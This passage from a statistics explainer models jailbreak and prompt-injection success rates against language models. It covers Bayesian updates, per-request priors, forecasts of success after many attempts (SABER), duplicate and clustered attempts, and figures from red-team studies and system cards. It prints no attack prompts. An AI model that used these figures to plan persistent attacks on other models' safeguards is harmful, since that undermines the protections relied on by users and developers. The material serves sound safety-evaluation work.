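Suppose the developer already knows, perhaps from tests on a sister model, that the fix divides the odds by three. The old log can then supply a prior for the new version. If the old odds have the distribution BetaPrime(a, b), the new odds are τ times as large, with τ = 1/3, and their density is proportional to

r^(a−1) (1 + r/τ)^(−a−b).

No beta distribution for the rate corresponds exactly to this prior, and updating it leads, as noted earlier, to the larger family that Laurent describes. The density of that family is proportional to

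r^(c−1) (1 + r)^(−κ) (1 + r/τ)^(κ−c−d),

and the rescaled prior is the case c = a, d = b and κ = 0. Multiplying by the likelihood, r^s (1 + r)^(−n), adds s to the exponent of r and subtracts n from the exponent of 1 + r, while the last factor stays the same. The update is therefore

(c, d, κ, τ) → (c + s, d + h, κ + n, τ).

The new parameter κ counts the attempts on the new version, and τ never changes. The idea goes back to Chen and Novick (1984), in *Bayesian Analysis for Binomial Models with Generalized Beta Prior Distributions*, who found that a three-parameter prior on the rate leads to a four-parameter posterior. CRAN's *Bayesian applications*, a guide to Laurent's *gbeta* package, also writes the family in terms of the rate p, with a density proportional to

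p^(c−1) (1 − p)^(d−1) [1 + (1/τ − 1)p]^k.

In this form only c and d change, by s and h, so updating is again a matter of adding two counts.

In the example, the old log gives BetaPrime(13, 189). Rescaling it by 1/3 and adding 4 jailbreaks and 196 holds gives c = 17, d = 385 and κ = 200. The posterior mean odds are about 0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.035. The new log alone, with a flat-rate prior, gives a wider interval, from 0.008 to 0.053.

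When jailbreaks are rare, dividing the odds by three is nearly equivalent to tripling b, so the team could get almost the same answer more simply by using BetaPrime(13, 567) as the prior and applying the ordinary update. The larger family is worth using only when jailbreaks are common.

Both methods require a known factor. If the fix had no effect and the new log again had 12 jailbreaks in 200 attempts, the rescaled prior would lower the posterior odds to about 0.034, little more than half of the observed 0.064. A developer who only hopes for a threefold improvement should leave τ out and estimate the odds ratio from the two logs.

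## What happens when some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others?

The update is still correct when some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, as long as the red team draws each request at random from a large pool and attempts it only once, as in the running example. Before the draw, every attempt has the same probability of success, equal to the average rate over the pool. If half the requests always break and half never do, a randomly chosen request breaks with probability one half, just as it would if every request had a rate of 50%. The draws are also independent, so the attempts are i.i.d. and the pooled counts give the correct posterior for the odds at the average rate.

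When some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, the pooled success rate overstates how many will break under repeated attempts. Suppose a red team makes 20 attempts on each of 100 requests. Ten of the requests break on half of attempts, and the other 90 never break. The expected total is about 100 jailbreaks in 2,000 attempts, a pooled rate of 5%. If every request had that rate, ASR@20, the share of requests that break at least once in 20 attempts, would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. It is actually 10%, because the ten weak requests are almost certain to break within 20 attempts and the rest never will.

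The 64% is the chance of success for a different attacker, who picks a new request at random for each of 20 attempts and will settle for any harmful response. Feng and colleagues derive formulas for both kinds of attacker. For the one who keeps trying the same request, pooling overstates the chance of success whenever requests differ in difficulty and N is above 1. This happens because (1 − p)^N is convex in p, which is also why long clean runs were more likely than the mean rate suggested.

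### What is a repeated attempt worth?

Pooling also makes the average rate look more certain than it is. Let μ be the average rate in the pool and V the variance of the rates across requests. The outcome of one attempt on a random request, scored as 1 or 0, has variance μ(1 − μ). Two attempts on the same request share its rate p, so both are jailbreaks with a probability equal to the average of p², which is μ² + V. Their covariance is therefore V. The number of jailbreaks in m attempts on one request has a variance made up of m single variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

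mμ(1 − μ) + m(m − 1)V = mμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], with ρ = V / [μ(1 − μ)].

Here ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same request. It is 0 if all requests have the same success rate, and 1 if the attempts on each request either all succeed or all fail. If attempts were independent, the number of successes in m attempts would have variance mμ(1 − μ). Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. With m attempts on each request, n attempts in total give about as precise an estimate of the average rate as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] attempts that each use a different request.

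In the example, V is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225 and ρ is 0.0225/0.0475, or 9/19. With m = 20 the factor is 10, so the 2,000 attempts give as much information about the average rate as 200 independent attempts would. With a prior that is flat on the rate, the pooled counts give a 95% interval from 4.1% to 6.0% for the average rate. Dividing both counts by 10 before the update accounts for the differences between requests and widens the interval to 2.8% to 9.0%.

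If the rates follow Beta(a, b), their variance is μ(1 − μ) / (a + b + 1), and the correlation is simply

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1).

Feng and colleagues ran simulations with a = 0.4, b = 4 and 159 requests. The average rate is then 9.1% and ρ is 0.185. With 50 attempts per request, the factor is 10.1, so 7,950 attempts are worth about 790 independent ones. Increasing the number of attempts per request, m, can only raise this toward a limit of 159/ρ, or about 859, because retrying the same requests doesn't show how requests outside the sample would behave.

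This loss matters only if the conclusion is meant to cover requests that weren't tested. A developer who wants the average rate on one fixed list of 100 requests has no uncertainty about which requests are on it. The relevant variance for each attempt is then the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.025 in the example. The pooled calculation uses 0.0475, so its interval is too wide for a fixed list.

### A separate prior for each request

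The repair is to give each request its own odds and let the requests share a prior. Request i has unknown odds with the distribution BetaPrime(a, b). After s_i jailbreaks and h_i holds on that request, its posterior is

BetaPrime(a + s_i, b + h_i).

This is the same addition as before, but a and b now describe how requests differ, and the team can estimate them from the log. For given a and b, the probability of one request's results is proportional to B(a + s_i, b + h_i) / B(a, b). Multiplying these terms over all requests gives a likelihood for a and b, which a computer can maximise. Statisticians call this *empirical Bayes*.

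The shared prior pulls the estimates for unusual requests towards the rest. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, a request that was never jailbroken in 50 attempts has a posterior mean success rate of 0.7%, compared with an observed rate of 0%. A request jailbroken in 5 of 50 attempts has a mean of 9.9%, close to its observed 10%. One jailbroken in 1 of only 2 attempts has a mean of 22%, far below its observed 50%, because such high rates are uncommon among the other requests.

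Kher and colleagues estimated a separate posterior for each request, without a shared prior. Their results show both the value of looking at each request and the drawback of not sharing information between requests. On JailbreakBench, GPT-4o mini, a model from July 2024, refused 95 of the 100 requests more than 95% of the time, but there was a 90% posterior probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. If so, an attacker who wanted that response would get it on almost every attempt, which the average refusal rate doesn't show.

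Kher and colleagues' estimates depended heavily on the prior when attempts were few. They tried five symmetric priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), and estimated how many of the 100 requests the model refused more than 95% of the time. After five attempts per request, the average error differed by 60 requests between the best prior and the worst. For example, if the model has refused a request five times out of five, the flat prior gives a 26% probability that its refusal rate is above 95%, while Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives 89%. Fitting a and b to the whole log would base the choice of prior on the results, and Kher and colleagues list sharing information between requests in this way as future work.

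With only a few requests, the fitted a and b are uncertain, and treating them as known makes the intervals too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues avoid this by putting priors on the average rate μ and on the sum d = a + b. They draw many pairs of μ and d from these priors, weight each pair by the probability it gives the observed counts, and take quantiles of the weighted values of μ. They designed the method for groups of exam questions about the same passage, which have the same structure as groups of attempts on the same request.

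In their simulations, this was the only method whose intervals contained the true average rate as often as they should at every sample size. Wilson intervals, which had done well with independent questions, failed because they don't account for the grouping. Standard errors adjusted for the grouping also fell short in small samples. The test favoured the winning method because the simulated rates came from the same beta model and priors that it assumes. Even so, the other methods' failures show that correcting for grouping takes more than a large-sample formula.

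### Predicting the success of a persistent attacker

The shared prior also gives a forecast of ASR@N for values of N that the red team can't afford to test. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the chance of a clean run under Beta(a, b):

1 − ASR@N = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b) ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a).

For large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls as N^(−a). Near zero, the beta density is proportional to p^(a−1), so the share of requests with success rates below x is proportional to x^a. Most requests still unbroken after N attempts have success rates below about 1/N, and setting x = 1/N gives the power law. The table compares the two kinds of attacker for a = 0.4 and b = 4.

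| Attempts N | Chance of a jailbreak, new request each time | Chance of a jailbreak, same request each time (ASR@N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 20 | 85% | 52% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 89% |

Feng and colleagues built their forecasting method, SABER, on this law. It fits a and b to a small number of attempts per request and then extrapolates. The version that worked best in most cases starts from the ASR the team has already measured at n attempts and uses only the fitted a:

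ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

If a is 0.4 and 26% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, about 10% should remain unbroken after 1,000, because the formula multiplies 26% by (100/1,000)^0.4, or 0.398. Starting from a measured ASR removes the need for b and corrects some of the error when the rates don't quite follow a beta distribution.

Researchers tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They used three attack methods, two judges and two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for a total of 12 combinations. For each request in each combination, they collected 10,000 attempts to establish the true ASR@1000, then gave SABER a random 100 of them. The baseline took each request's observed share of jailbreaks as its true rate.

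SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12 errors in its results table average 1.66, which is also the figure in the abstract. These are the results for one of the judges:

| Attack method and model | Fitted a | Fitted b | Average rate a / (a + b) | True ASR@1000 | SABER | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
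| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| ADV-LLM on Llama 3.1 8B | 1.44 | 0.67 | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text augmentation on GPT-4.1 mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1 mini | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 100% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 5.55 | 10% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

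The baseline underestimates jailbreak success because it assigns a rate of zero to every request that resisted all 100 attempts. Under a beta prior with a = 0.4 and b = 4, such a request has about a 60% chance of being jailbroken by the thousandth attempt. SABER's remaining errors also tend to be underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test. Its largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the actual figure was 88.6%.

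The average success rate is a poor guide to which attack will break more requests after many attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM has nearly twice the average rate of text augmentation, which only makes random changes to the letters of a prompt. But text augmentation has overtaken it by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 attempts it has broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. This happens because text augmentation has a larger fitted a, 0.37 compared with 0.16. Halving the share of unbroken requests takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is about 6.5 times as many for text augmentation and 76 times as many for ADV-LLM. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small a means risk grows rapidly, but their own formula implies that it grows slowly.

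The mean odds across requests can also be useless. In four of the 12 combinations, all with ADV-LLM, the fitted b was below 1, which makes the mean odds infinite. A team that wants a single figure on the odds scale can convert the average success rate to odds instead.

ASR@N can change a lot even when the average success rate for one attempt stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, under many different sampling settings. The average rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one jailbreak in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At low temperature, a model gives nearly the same response every time, so most requests have a success rate near 0 or 1 and repeated attempts add little. Raising the temperature lowered the rate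 for many requests but lifted others slightly above zero.

Small increases in a request's success rate near zero can raise ASR@49 a lot. A request whose rate rises from 0 to 2% has a 63% chance of being jailbroken within 49 attempts, while one whose rate drops from 60% to 40% is still almost certain to be. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated 160 undisguised requests 50 times each on the 7-billion-parameter version, at a temperature of 2.0, and found a jailbreak for 83% of them. An earlier evaluation had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though it used a different judge. A new attack that gets many tries should therefore have to beat simply repeating the undisguised request.

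### How should a team divide its attempts?

To estimate only the average rate, a team should make one attempt per request and use as many requests as it can. When a = 0.4 and b = 4, making 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests gives an estimate only as precise as one attempt on each of 3,750 requests. Making 50 attempts on each of 200 requests is only as precise as one attempt on each of 993. The same 10,000 attempts could instead have covered 10,000 requests.

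One attempt per request gives no information about how much the requests differ. Beta(0.4, 4) and Beta(40, 400) have the same mean, so they give the same probability to any log of single attempts, but they imply very different values of ASR@1000. A team that wants to forecast ASR@N therefore has to repeat some requests. Feng and colleagues found that, with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of a was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. In their tests on real models with about 800 attempts in total, 10 attempts on each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points, compared with about 3.4 to 3.5 points for 20 attempts on each of 40 requests or 5 on each of 159.

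A team can also use the results so far to choose the next request. The algorithm of Kher and colleagues picks the request whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty about how many refusal rates lie above a threshold. On JailbreakBench, this saved between 54% and 84% of the attempts for thresholds from 50% to 80%. It saved none at 95%, because nearly all the requests were about equally hard to place above or below that threshold.

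Choosing requests this way leaves the separate posteriors valid, for the same reason that the stopping rule usually doesn't matter, but it distorts the pooled rate. If the team in the example had given each of the ten weak requests 40 attempts instead of 20, it would have expected 200 jailbreaks in 2,200 attempts, or 9.1%, even though the model had not changed. Avoiding this distortion requires the counts for each request, which many published reports leave out. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published success rates are easier to interpret when they come with records of individual attempts and failure rates at several values of N.

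### When requests resemble one another

Separate requests may not be independent either. A list might include ten rewordings of the same question about phishing, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. The formula for information loss then applies to groups of similar requests as well as to repeated attempts on one request.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) handles differences between requests by grouping similar ones automatically. A language model turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups requests with similar numbers. All the requests in a group share one jailbreak success rate, which has a flat beta prior, and every group has equal weight in the overall average. The right number of groups is unknown, so the method tries many and gives more weight to those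 that fit the counts better.

Grouping prompts was tested on four sets of 36 to 64 prompts from Garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The models were Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, both small and several generations old. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping reduced the error in predicting results for prompts left out of the fit by 4% to 73%.

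The method also counts each group of similar prompts only once in the average. On one set of 58 prompts, which included a large group, this lowered the estimated success rate against Mamba from 31% to about 26%. The interval also narrowed, from 22–40% to 24–28%, even though the method finds fewer independent samples. It narrowed because it now describes the average over the groups in this test and leaves out the uncertainty about which groups another test would contain. It is therefore too narrow for a claim about attacks in general.

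### Requests that never break

A single beta distribution may not fit the rates well. Any beta distribution gives every request a rate above zero, so ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. But some requests may be impossible to jailbreak with a given attack, for instance because a filter blocks them before the model can respond. The invented example has 90 such requests, and the code below fits a beta distribution to it.

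```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import minimize
from scipy.special import betaln

s = np.array([10] * 10 + [0] * 90)    # jailbreaks on each request
h = 20 - s                            # holds on each request

def loss(x):
    a, b = np.exp(x)                  # keeps both parameters positive
    return -np.sum(betaln(a + s, b + h) - betaln(a, b))

a, b = np.exp(minimize(loss, [0, 0], method="Nelder-Mead").x)
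print(a, b)                           # about 0.026 and 0.71

for N in (20, 1000):                  # forecasts of ASR@N
    print(1 - np.exp(betaln(a, b + N) - betaln(a, b)))   # 0.10, 0.19
```

The fit matches the true ASR@20 of 10%, but it predicts 19% for ASR@1000, when the true figure stays at 10% however many more attempts are made. The beta distribution can account for the 90 clean requests only through very low success rates, and even very low rates produce jailbreaks after enough attempts.

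The usual reply is to add a mass at zero. A share w of the requests has a rate of exactly zero, and the rates of the others follow Beta(a, b). The unbroken share then becomes

1 − ASR@N = w + (1 − w) × B(a, b + N) / B(a, b),

and ASR@N levels off at 1 − w. Feng and colleagues give an approximate version of this formula and note that a team can treat requests that always break in a similar way. A lump of probability at zero is much more plausible for an individual request than for a model's overall rate.

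One jailbreak proves that a request is breakable, while holds only make it more likely that the request belongs to the unbreakable share. After m holds and no jailbreaks, the probability that it does is

w / [w + (1 − w) × B(a, b + m) / B(a, b)].

With w = 0.3, a = 0.4 and b = 4, the probability that a request's jailbreak success rate is exactly zero is 56% after 50 holds and 80% after 1,000. Even a long clean run leaves doubt, because no practical test can distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero. Several combinations of w and a can therefore fit a short log about equally well but give different values of ASR@1000.

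Feng and colleagues checked whether a single beta distribution fitted their 12 combinations. Nine passed a statistical test at the 5% level. In the other three, the results were borderline or too many requests had observed rates near 0 or 1. SABER's average error was 2.9 points for those three and 1.2 for the nine that passed, though one large miss accounts for most of the gap. Feng and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly robust to a poor fit, but they measured these errors when extrapolating only tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000.

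The most direct way to settle the question is to make more attempts on the requests that have not yet broken. In the invented example, the fitted beta distribution implies that about 9 of these 90 requests will break by the thousandth attempt, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that none will. If the team makes those attempts and all 90 requests still hold, it can reject the single beta distribution. It still can't rule out jailbreaks at a million attempts, so a forecast of ASR@N should state the largest number of attempts per request used to make it.

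## What happens when one attempt affects the next?

Even if all requests are equally hard to jailbreak, the counts can be misleading when earlier attempts affect later ones. An attacker may learn from a refusal, a developer may patch the model halfway through the test, or a script may send the same prompt twice. The i.i.d. assumption rules all of this out, but the update requires only that the order of the results carry no information.

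### When the order carries no information

Statisticians call a sequence of attempts *exchangeable* if every ordering of the same outcomes has the same probability. A jailbreak followed by two holds is then as probable as two holds followed by a jailbreak.

Exchangeability means that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability, which is a weaker condition than independence. With a flat prior on the rate, the chance that the first attempt is a jailbreak is 1/2. If it is, the chance that the second is also a jailbreak rises to 2/3, so the attempts are not independent from the team's point of view. The order still doesn't matter, because a jailbreak followed by a hold has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does a hold followed by a jailbreak.

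Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability is all the update needs. If a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable and could continue indefinitely, there is a distribution π on the rates between 0 and 1 such that

P(log) = ∫ p^s (1 − p)^h π(dp).

The right-hand side is the i.i.d. likelihood averaged over a prior. A team that treats the order of attempts as irrelevant is therefore reasoning as if the model had one fixed, unknown jailbreak rate with prior π. The theorem guarantees only that some prior exists. *Bayesian Modelling with the Binomial Model*, a set of lecture notes from McGill University, starts from this formula and derives the beta update by choosing a beta distribution for π. It also tries a normal prior on the log odds, which needs numerical integration.

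The condition that attempts "could continue indefinitely" matters when the list of requests is short. Suppose a list has two requests, one that always jailbreaks the model and one that never does, and the team tries each once in random order. The order carries no information, but if the first attempt succeeds, the second must fail. No prior on a fixed success rate can produce this, because under any such prior, seeing an outcome never makes that outcome less likely on the next attempt. The problem is negligible when a team draws a few hundred requests from a very large pool.

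A team can largely secure exchangeability by drawing requests at random, opening a new conversation for each and keeping the attack fixed. Shuffling the results afterwards doesn't help, because it leaves the counts unchanged and erases the original order, which could have shown that the attempts weren't exchangeable.

If the log keeps the attempts in their original order, there is a simple check for exchangeability, which is to count the pairs of consecutive jailbreaks. If s jailbreaks fall at random among n attempts, the expected number of pairs is s(s − 1)/n. For 12 jailbreaks in 200 attempts that is 0.66, and only about one random ordering in 500 has four or more pairs. If a log of that size has eight, the attempts are almost certainly not exchangeable.

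### Copies of the same attempt

Sending the same prompt again provides no new evidence if the model always gives the same response. This can happen when the temperature is zero, the random seed is fixed, or a cache returns a stored response.

Suppose a team sends each of 50 prompts 20 times to a deterministic model, and 2 of the prompts break it. The log has 40 jailbreaks and 960 holds, and a flat prior on the rate gives a 95% interval from 3.0% to 5.4%. But repeating a prompt always gives the same result, so the team should count only 2 jailbreaks and 48 holds, which give an interval from 1.2% to 13.5%. The mistake is worse when nothing breaks. Counting 300 copies of one clean attempt separately gives a 95% upper bound of 0.99% on the rate, while counting them as one hold gives a bound of 78%.

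The remedy is to count distinct attempts, treating two attempts as the same if they share the prompt, the model and all the settings. The team has to identify copies by what it sent, because different prompts can receive the same stock refusal. At a higher temperature, however, repeating a prompt generates a new response each time. Those repeats provide evidence about that prompt but little about others, so the team can account for them with a separate prior for each request.

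Benchmark designers already remove many duplicate prompts. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench chosen to exclude duplicates and near-duplicates. They repeated each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, because deterministic responses would have hidden the variation that ordinary users encounter. Near-duplicates are harder to handle than exact copies, since two prompts that differ by a comma are not the same attempt but are not independent either. Grouping them, as in the previous section, is safer than deleting some by eye.

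### Attackers who learn

When an attacker reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt, the jailbreak rate rises during the session, and the pooled rate averages over those changes. If the rate climbs steadily from 1% to 9%, the pooled rate is about 5%, which is too high for the start of the next session and too low for the next attempt in the current session.

Success rates at several numbers of attempts can be used to check whether attempts are i.i.d. If they are, and 5% of first attempts succeed, 40% of targets should break within 10 attempts and 99.4% within 100. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts should do better. Developers publish such figures mostly for prompt injection, where the same arithmetic applies.

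The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one Anthropic model. Anthropic published figures for several others in its July 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanied Claude Opus 5, and added more in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1. The last column below shows what the first-attempt rate would imply if attempts were i.i.d.

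| Model | First attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Implied if i.i.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July) | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 (September) | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (September) | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
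| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Every reported figure is lower than i.i.d. attempts would produce. Rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1, whose first-attempt rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, but not the other gaps. VentureBeat reports a more extreme case from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts got through and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were i.i.d. at the 17.8% rate, 200 failures in a row would be practically impossible.

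These shortfalls could occur even if attackers learn, because targets differ in difficulty. The easy targets break early, so later attempts are increasingly made on hard ones and the success rate per attempt drops. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average success rate on targets that were still unbroken was about 3.9% per attempt for attempts 2 to 10 and 0.65% for attempts 11 to 100.

The two effects can also cancel. Suppose half of the targets can't be broken, and the success rate on the other half starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt. The overall first-attempt rate is 5%, and 39.6% of targets break within 10 attempts, close to the 40% that i.i.d. attempts would give. By 100 attempts the two rates differ widely, because no more than 50% of the targets can ever break. A match at one number of attempts is therefore weak evidence that attempts are i.i.d.

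One remedy is to have the attacker finish learning before the counted attempts begin. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan trains an attacking program on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new model, with 200 attempts per scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of all attempts succeeded, but all 200 attempts failed in 9 of the 40 scenarios. Since the attacker no longer changes, the attempts within a scenario can be exchangeable, and only the differences between scenarios need a correction. But the rate now describes an attacker that has practised on the test scenarios, which Anthropic calls a deliberately permissive assumption. Real attackers usually don't know the target's setup, and each further attempt raises their risk of detection.

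If the attacker must learn during the test, the team can estimate a separate rate for each position in the session. Let p_k be the probability of a jailbreak on attempt k when all earlier attempts in the session were holds. Each p_k has its own beta posterior, and the probability of at least one jailbreak within N attempts is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N).

For example, 100 sessions might produce 5 jailbreaks on the first attempt, 9 on the second among the 95 sessions still running, and 13 on the third among the remaining 86. With flat, independent priors, the posterior mean chance that a session survives all three attempts is 96/102 × 87/97 × 74/88, or 71%. The chance of a jailbreak within three attempts is therefore 29%, about twice the 14% expected if attempts were i.i.d. with the first-attempt rate of 5%.

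A team that cares only about the final result can instead treat each session as a single trial and count the sessions with and without a jailbreak. Either method requires the attacker to start each session afresh, because sessions are not independent if the attacker applies lessons from earlier ones.

### Fixes and new versions

After a patch, discarding the old counts wastes evidence if the change was small, and keeping them in full treats two models as one. A compromise is to multiply all the old counts by a factor δ between 0 and 1 whenever the model changes. If S and H are the running totals of jailbreaks and holds, then

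S → δS + s and H → δH + h,

and the posterior is BetaPrime(a + S, b + H), where a and b are the parameters of the original prior.

Multiplying the old counts by δ is the same as raising the old likelihood to the power δ, so the update stays conjugate. The likelihood r^S (1 + r)^(−S−H) becomes r^(δS) (1 + r)^(−δS−δH), which has the same form with smaller, possibly fractional, counts. Discounting the counts gives the same answer whether one works with the rate or the odds, but raising the whole posterior density to the power δ does not.

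Suppose a team tests three successive versions of a model with the same attack and judge, and records 12 jailbreaks in 200 attempts, then 4 in 200, then 1 in 100. If the team halves the running totals (δ = ½) before adding each new version's counts, the total of jailbreaks goes from 12 to 10 to 6, and the total of holds from 188 to 290 to 244.

| Treatment of old counts | Posterior for the third version | Mean rate | 95% interval |
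|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in full (δ = 1) | BetaPrime(18, 484) | 3.6% | 2.1% to 5.4% |
| Halve at each change (δ = ½) | BetaPrime(7, 245) | 2.8% | 1.1% to 5.1% |
| Discard (δ = 0) | BetaPrime(2, 100) | 2.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |

The choice of δ determines how much weight earlier batches keep in the posterior. If every batch has m attempts, the discounted total approaches m / (1 − δ), which equals two batches for δ = ½ and ten for δ = 0.9. The team can choose between values by comparing how well the beta-binomial forecast would have predicted the next batch under each one.

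```python
from scipy.stats import betabinom

batches = [(12, 188), (4, 196), (1, 99)]     # jailbreaks, holds

for d in (0, 0.5, 1):
    S = H = 0
    score = 1
    for i, (s, h) in enumerate(batches):
        S, H = d * S, d * H                  # discount the old counts
        if i > 0:                            # forecast, then update
            score *= betabinom.pmf(s, s + h, 1 + S, 1 + H)
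        S, H = S + s, H + h
    print(d, score)      # about 0.00005, 0.0021 and 0.00097
```

Halving the counts predicted the later batches about 42 times better than discarding them, but only about 2.1 times better than keeping them in full. Two transitions are too few to determine δ, so the team should report the result for several values of δ.

Discounting suits gradual drift better than a deliberate fix. It makes the prior for the new version vaguer but leaves the observed share of successes unchanged, although a developer who ships a patch expects the success rate to fall. It can also hide a regression for a while, because the old version's holds still count in the new version's favour. Estimating the odds ratio between the two versions is a more direct way to measure the effect of a single large change.

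The test can change while the model stays the same. The success rate of prompt injections against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% in Anthropic's July card and 4.8% in the September card. Between the two cards, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic switched on filters that can pass a request to an older model. The two sets of counts should therefore be kept separate, as if they came from two different models.

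### Stopping at the first jailbreak

Many attack programs stop as soon as they jailbreak the model. Like the stopping rules discussed earlier, this one leaves the posterior unchanged if the log contains every attempt, even though every successful session ends on a jailbreak.

If the true jailbreak rate is 5%, 20 sessions that each run until the first jailbreak will take about 400 attempts, giving 20 jailbreaks and 380 holds. With a flat prior, the posterior is BetaPrime(21, 381), and the mean rate is 5.2%. If the program saves only the prompts that worked, the log has 20 jailbreaks and no holds. The posterior is then BetaPrime(21, 1), with a mean rate of 95% and infinite mean odds. The error comes entirely from the missing holds, not from the stopping rule.

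If the team knows only whether each session broke and how many attempts it allowed, it can still estimate the success rate per attempt, p, provided the attempts are i.i.d. With a limit of N attempts, a session breaks with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^N. The team can put a beta prior on q, update it with the counts of broken and unbroken sessions, and convert the quantiles back with p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/N). For example, if 8 of 20 sessions break within 10 attempts, a flat prior on q gives a posterior median of 41% for q, which converts to a median of 5.1% for p, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 9.1%.

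Stopping at the first success distorts the pooled rate when some requests are harder than others, because the hard ones take up most of the attempts. If half of the requests have a success rate of 50% and half have 5%, the average is 27.5%. But an easy request takes 2 attempts on average and a hard one takes 20, so the pooled rate is about 2 successes in 22 attempts, or 9.1%. The separate posterior for each request is still correct.

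A developer might patch the model after each jailbreak, restart the count and publish only the final run with no successful jailbreaks. Discarding the earlier counts may be reasonable if the patches worked, but readers need those counts to judge whether they did.

### When jailbreaks come in clusters

Attempts can depend on each other even when the success rate has no upward or downward trend. An attacker who finds a prompt that works may reuse it for the next few requests, and a model that has complied once in a long conversation may keep complying. Successful jailbreaks then cluster, with long runs of failed attempts between them.

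A simple description of this is the Klotz model, which Jerome Klotz introduced in 1973. It has two parameters, the overall jailbreak rate p and the probability p_J that an attempt is a jailbreak if the one before it was. Let p_H be the probability of a jailbreak after a hold. The overall rate must stay the same from one attempt to the next, so

p = p × p_J + (1 − p) × p_H.

Rearranging gives p_H = (1 − p_J) × p / (1 − p), and in terms of the odds

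r = p_H / (1 − p_J).

The odds of a jailbreak equal the chance of entering a cluster divided by the chance of leaving it. Attempts are independent when p_J = p and positively correlated when p_J > p.

If the log contains jailbreaks, the team can account for dependence between attempts and still update by only adding counts. It gives separate beta priors to p_J, the probability of a jailbreak right after a jailbreak, and p_H, the probability of one right after a hold. Treating the first attempt as given, it then counts what followed each jailbreak and each hold. For example, a log of 200 attempts might begin and end with a hold and contain 12 jailbreaks, 8 of which came directly after another. Jailbreaks were then followed by 8 jailbreaks and 4 holds, and holds were followed by 4 jailbreaks and 183 holds. With flat priors, the posterior is Beta(9, 5) for p_J and Beta(5, 184) for p_H, which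 gives a 95% interval for the odds of about 0.02 to 0.23. Treating the attempts as exchangeable gives roughly 0.04 to 0.12, which is far too narrow because the 12 jailbreaks came in only four clusters.

A clean log gives no such help, because p_J describes what happens after a jailbreak and the team has never seen one. The probability of n holds in a row is

(1 − p)(1 − p_H)^(n−1),

and it depends strongly on p_J. The table shows it for 300 attempts at a rate of 1%, along with the number of independent holds that would be equally probable.

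| Chance that a jailbreak follows a jailbreak, p_J | Probability of 300 holds | Equivalent independent holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 303 |
| 1% (independent) | 4.9% | 300 |
| 50% | 22% | 152 |
| 90% | 73% | 31 |
| 99% | 96% | 4 |
| 100% | 99% | 1 |

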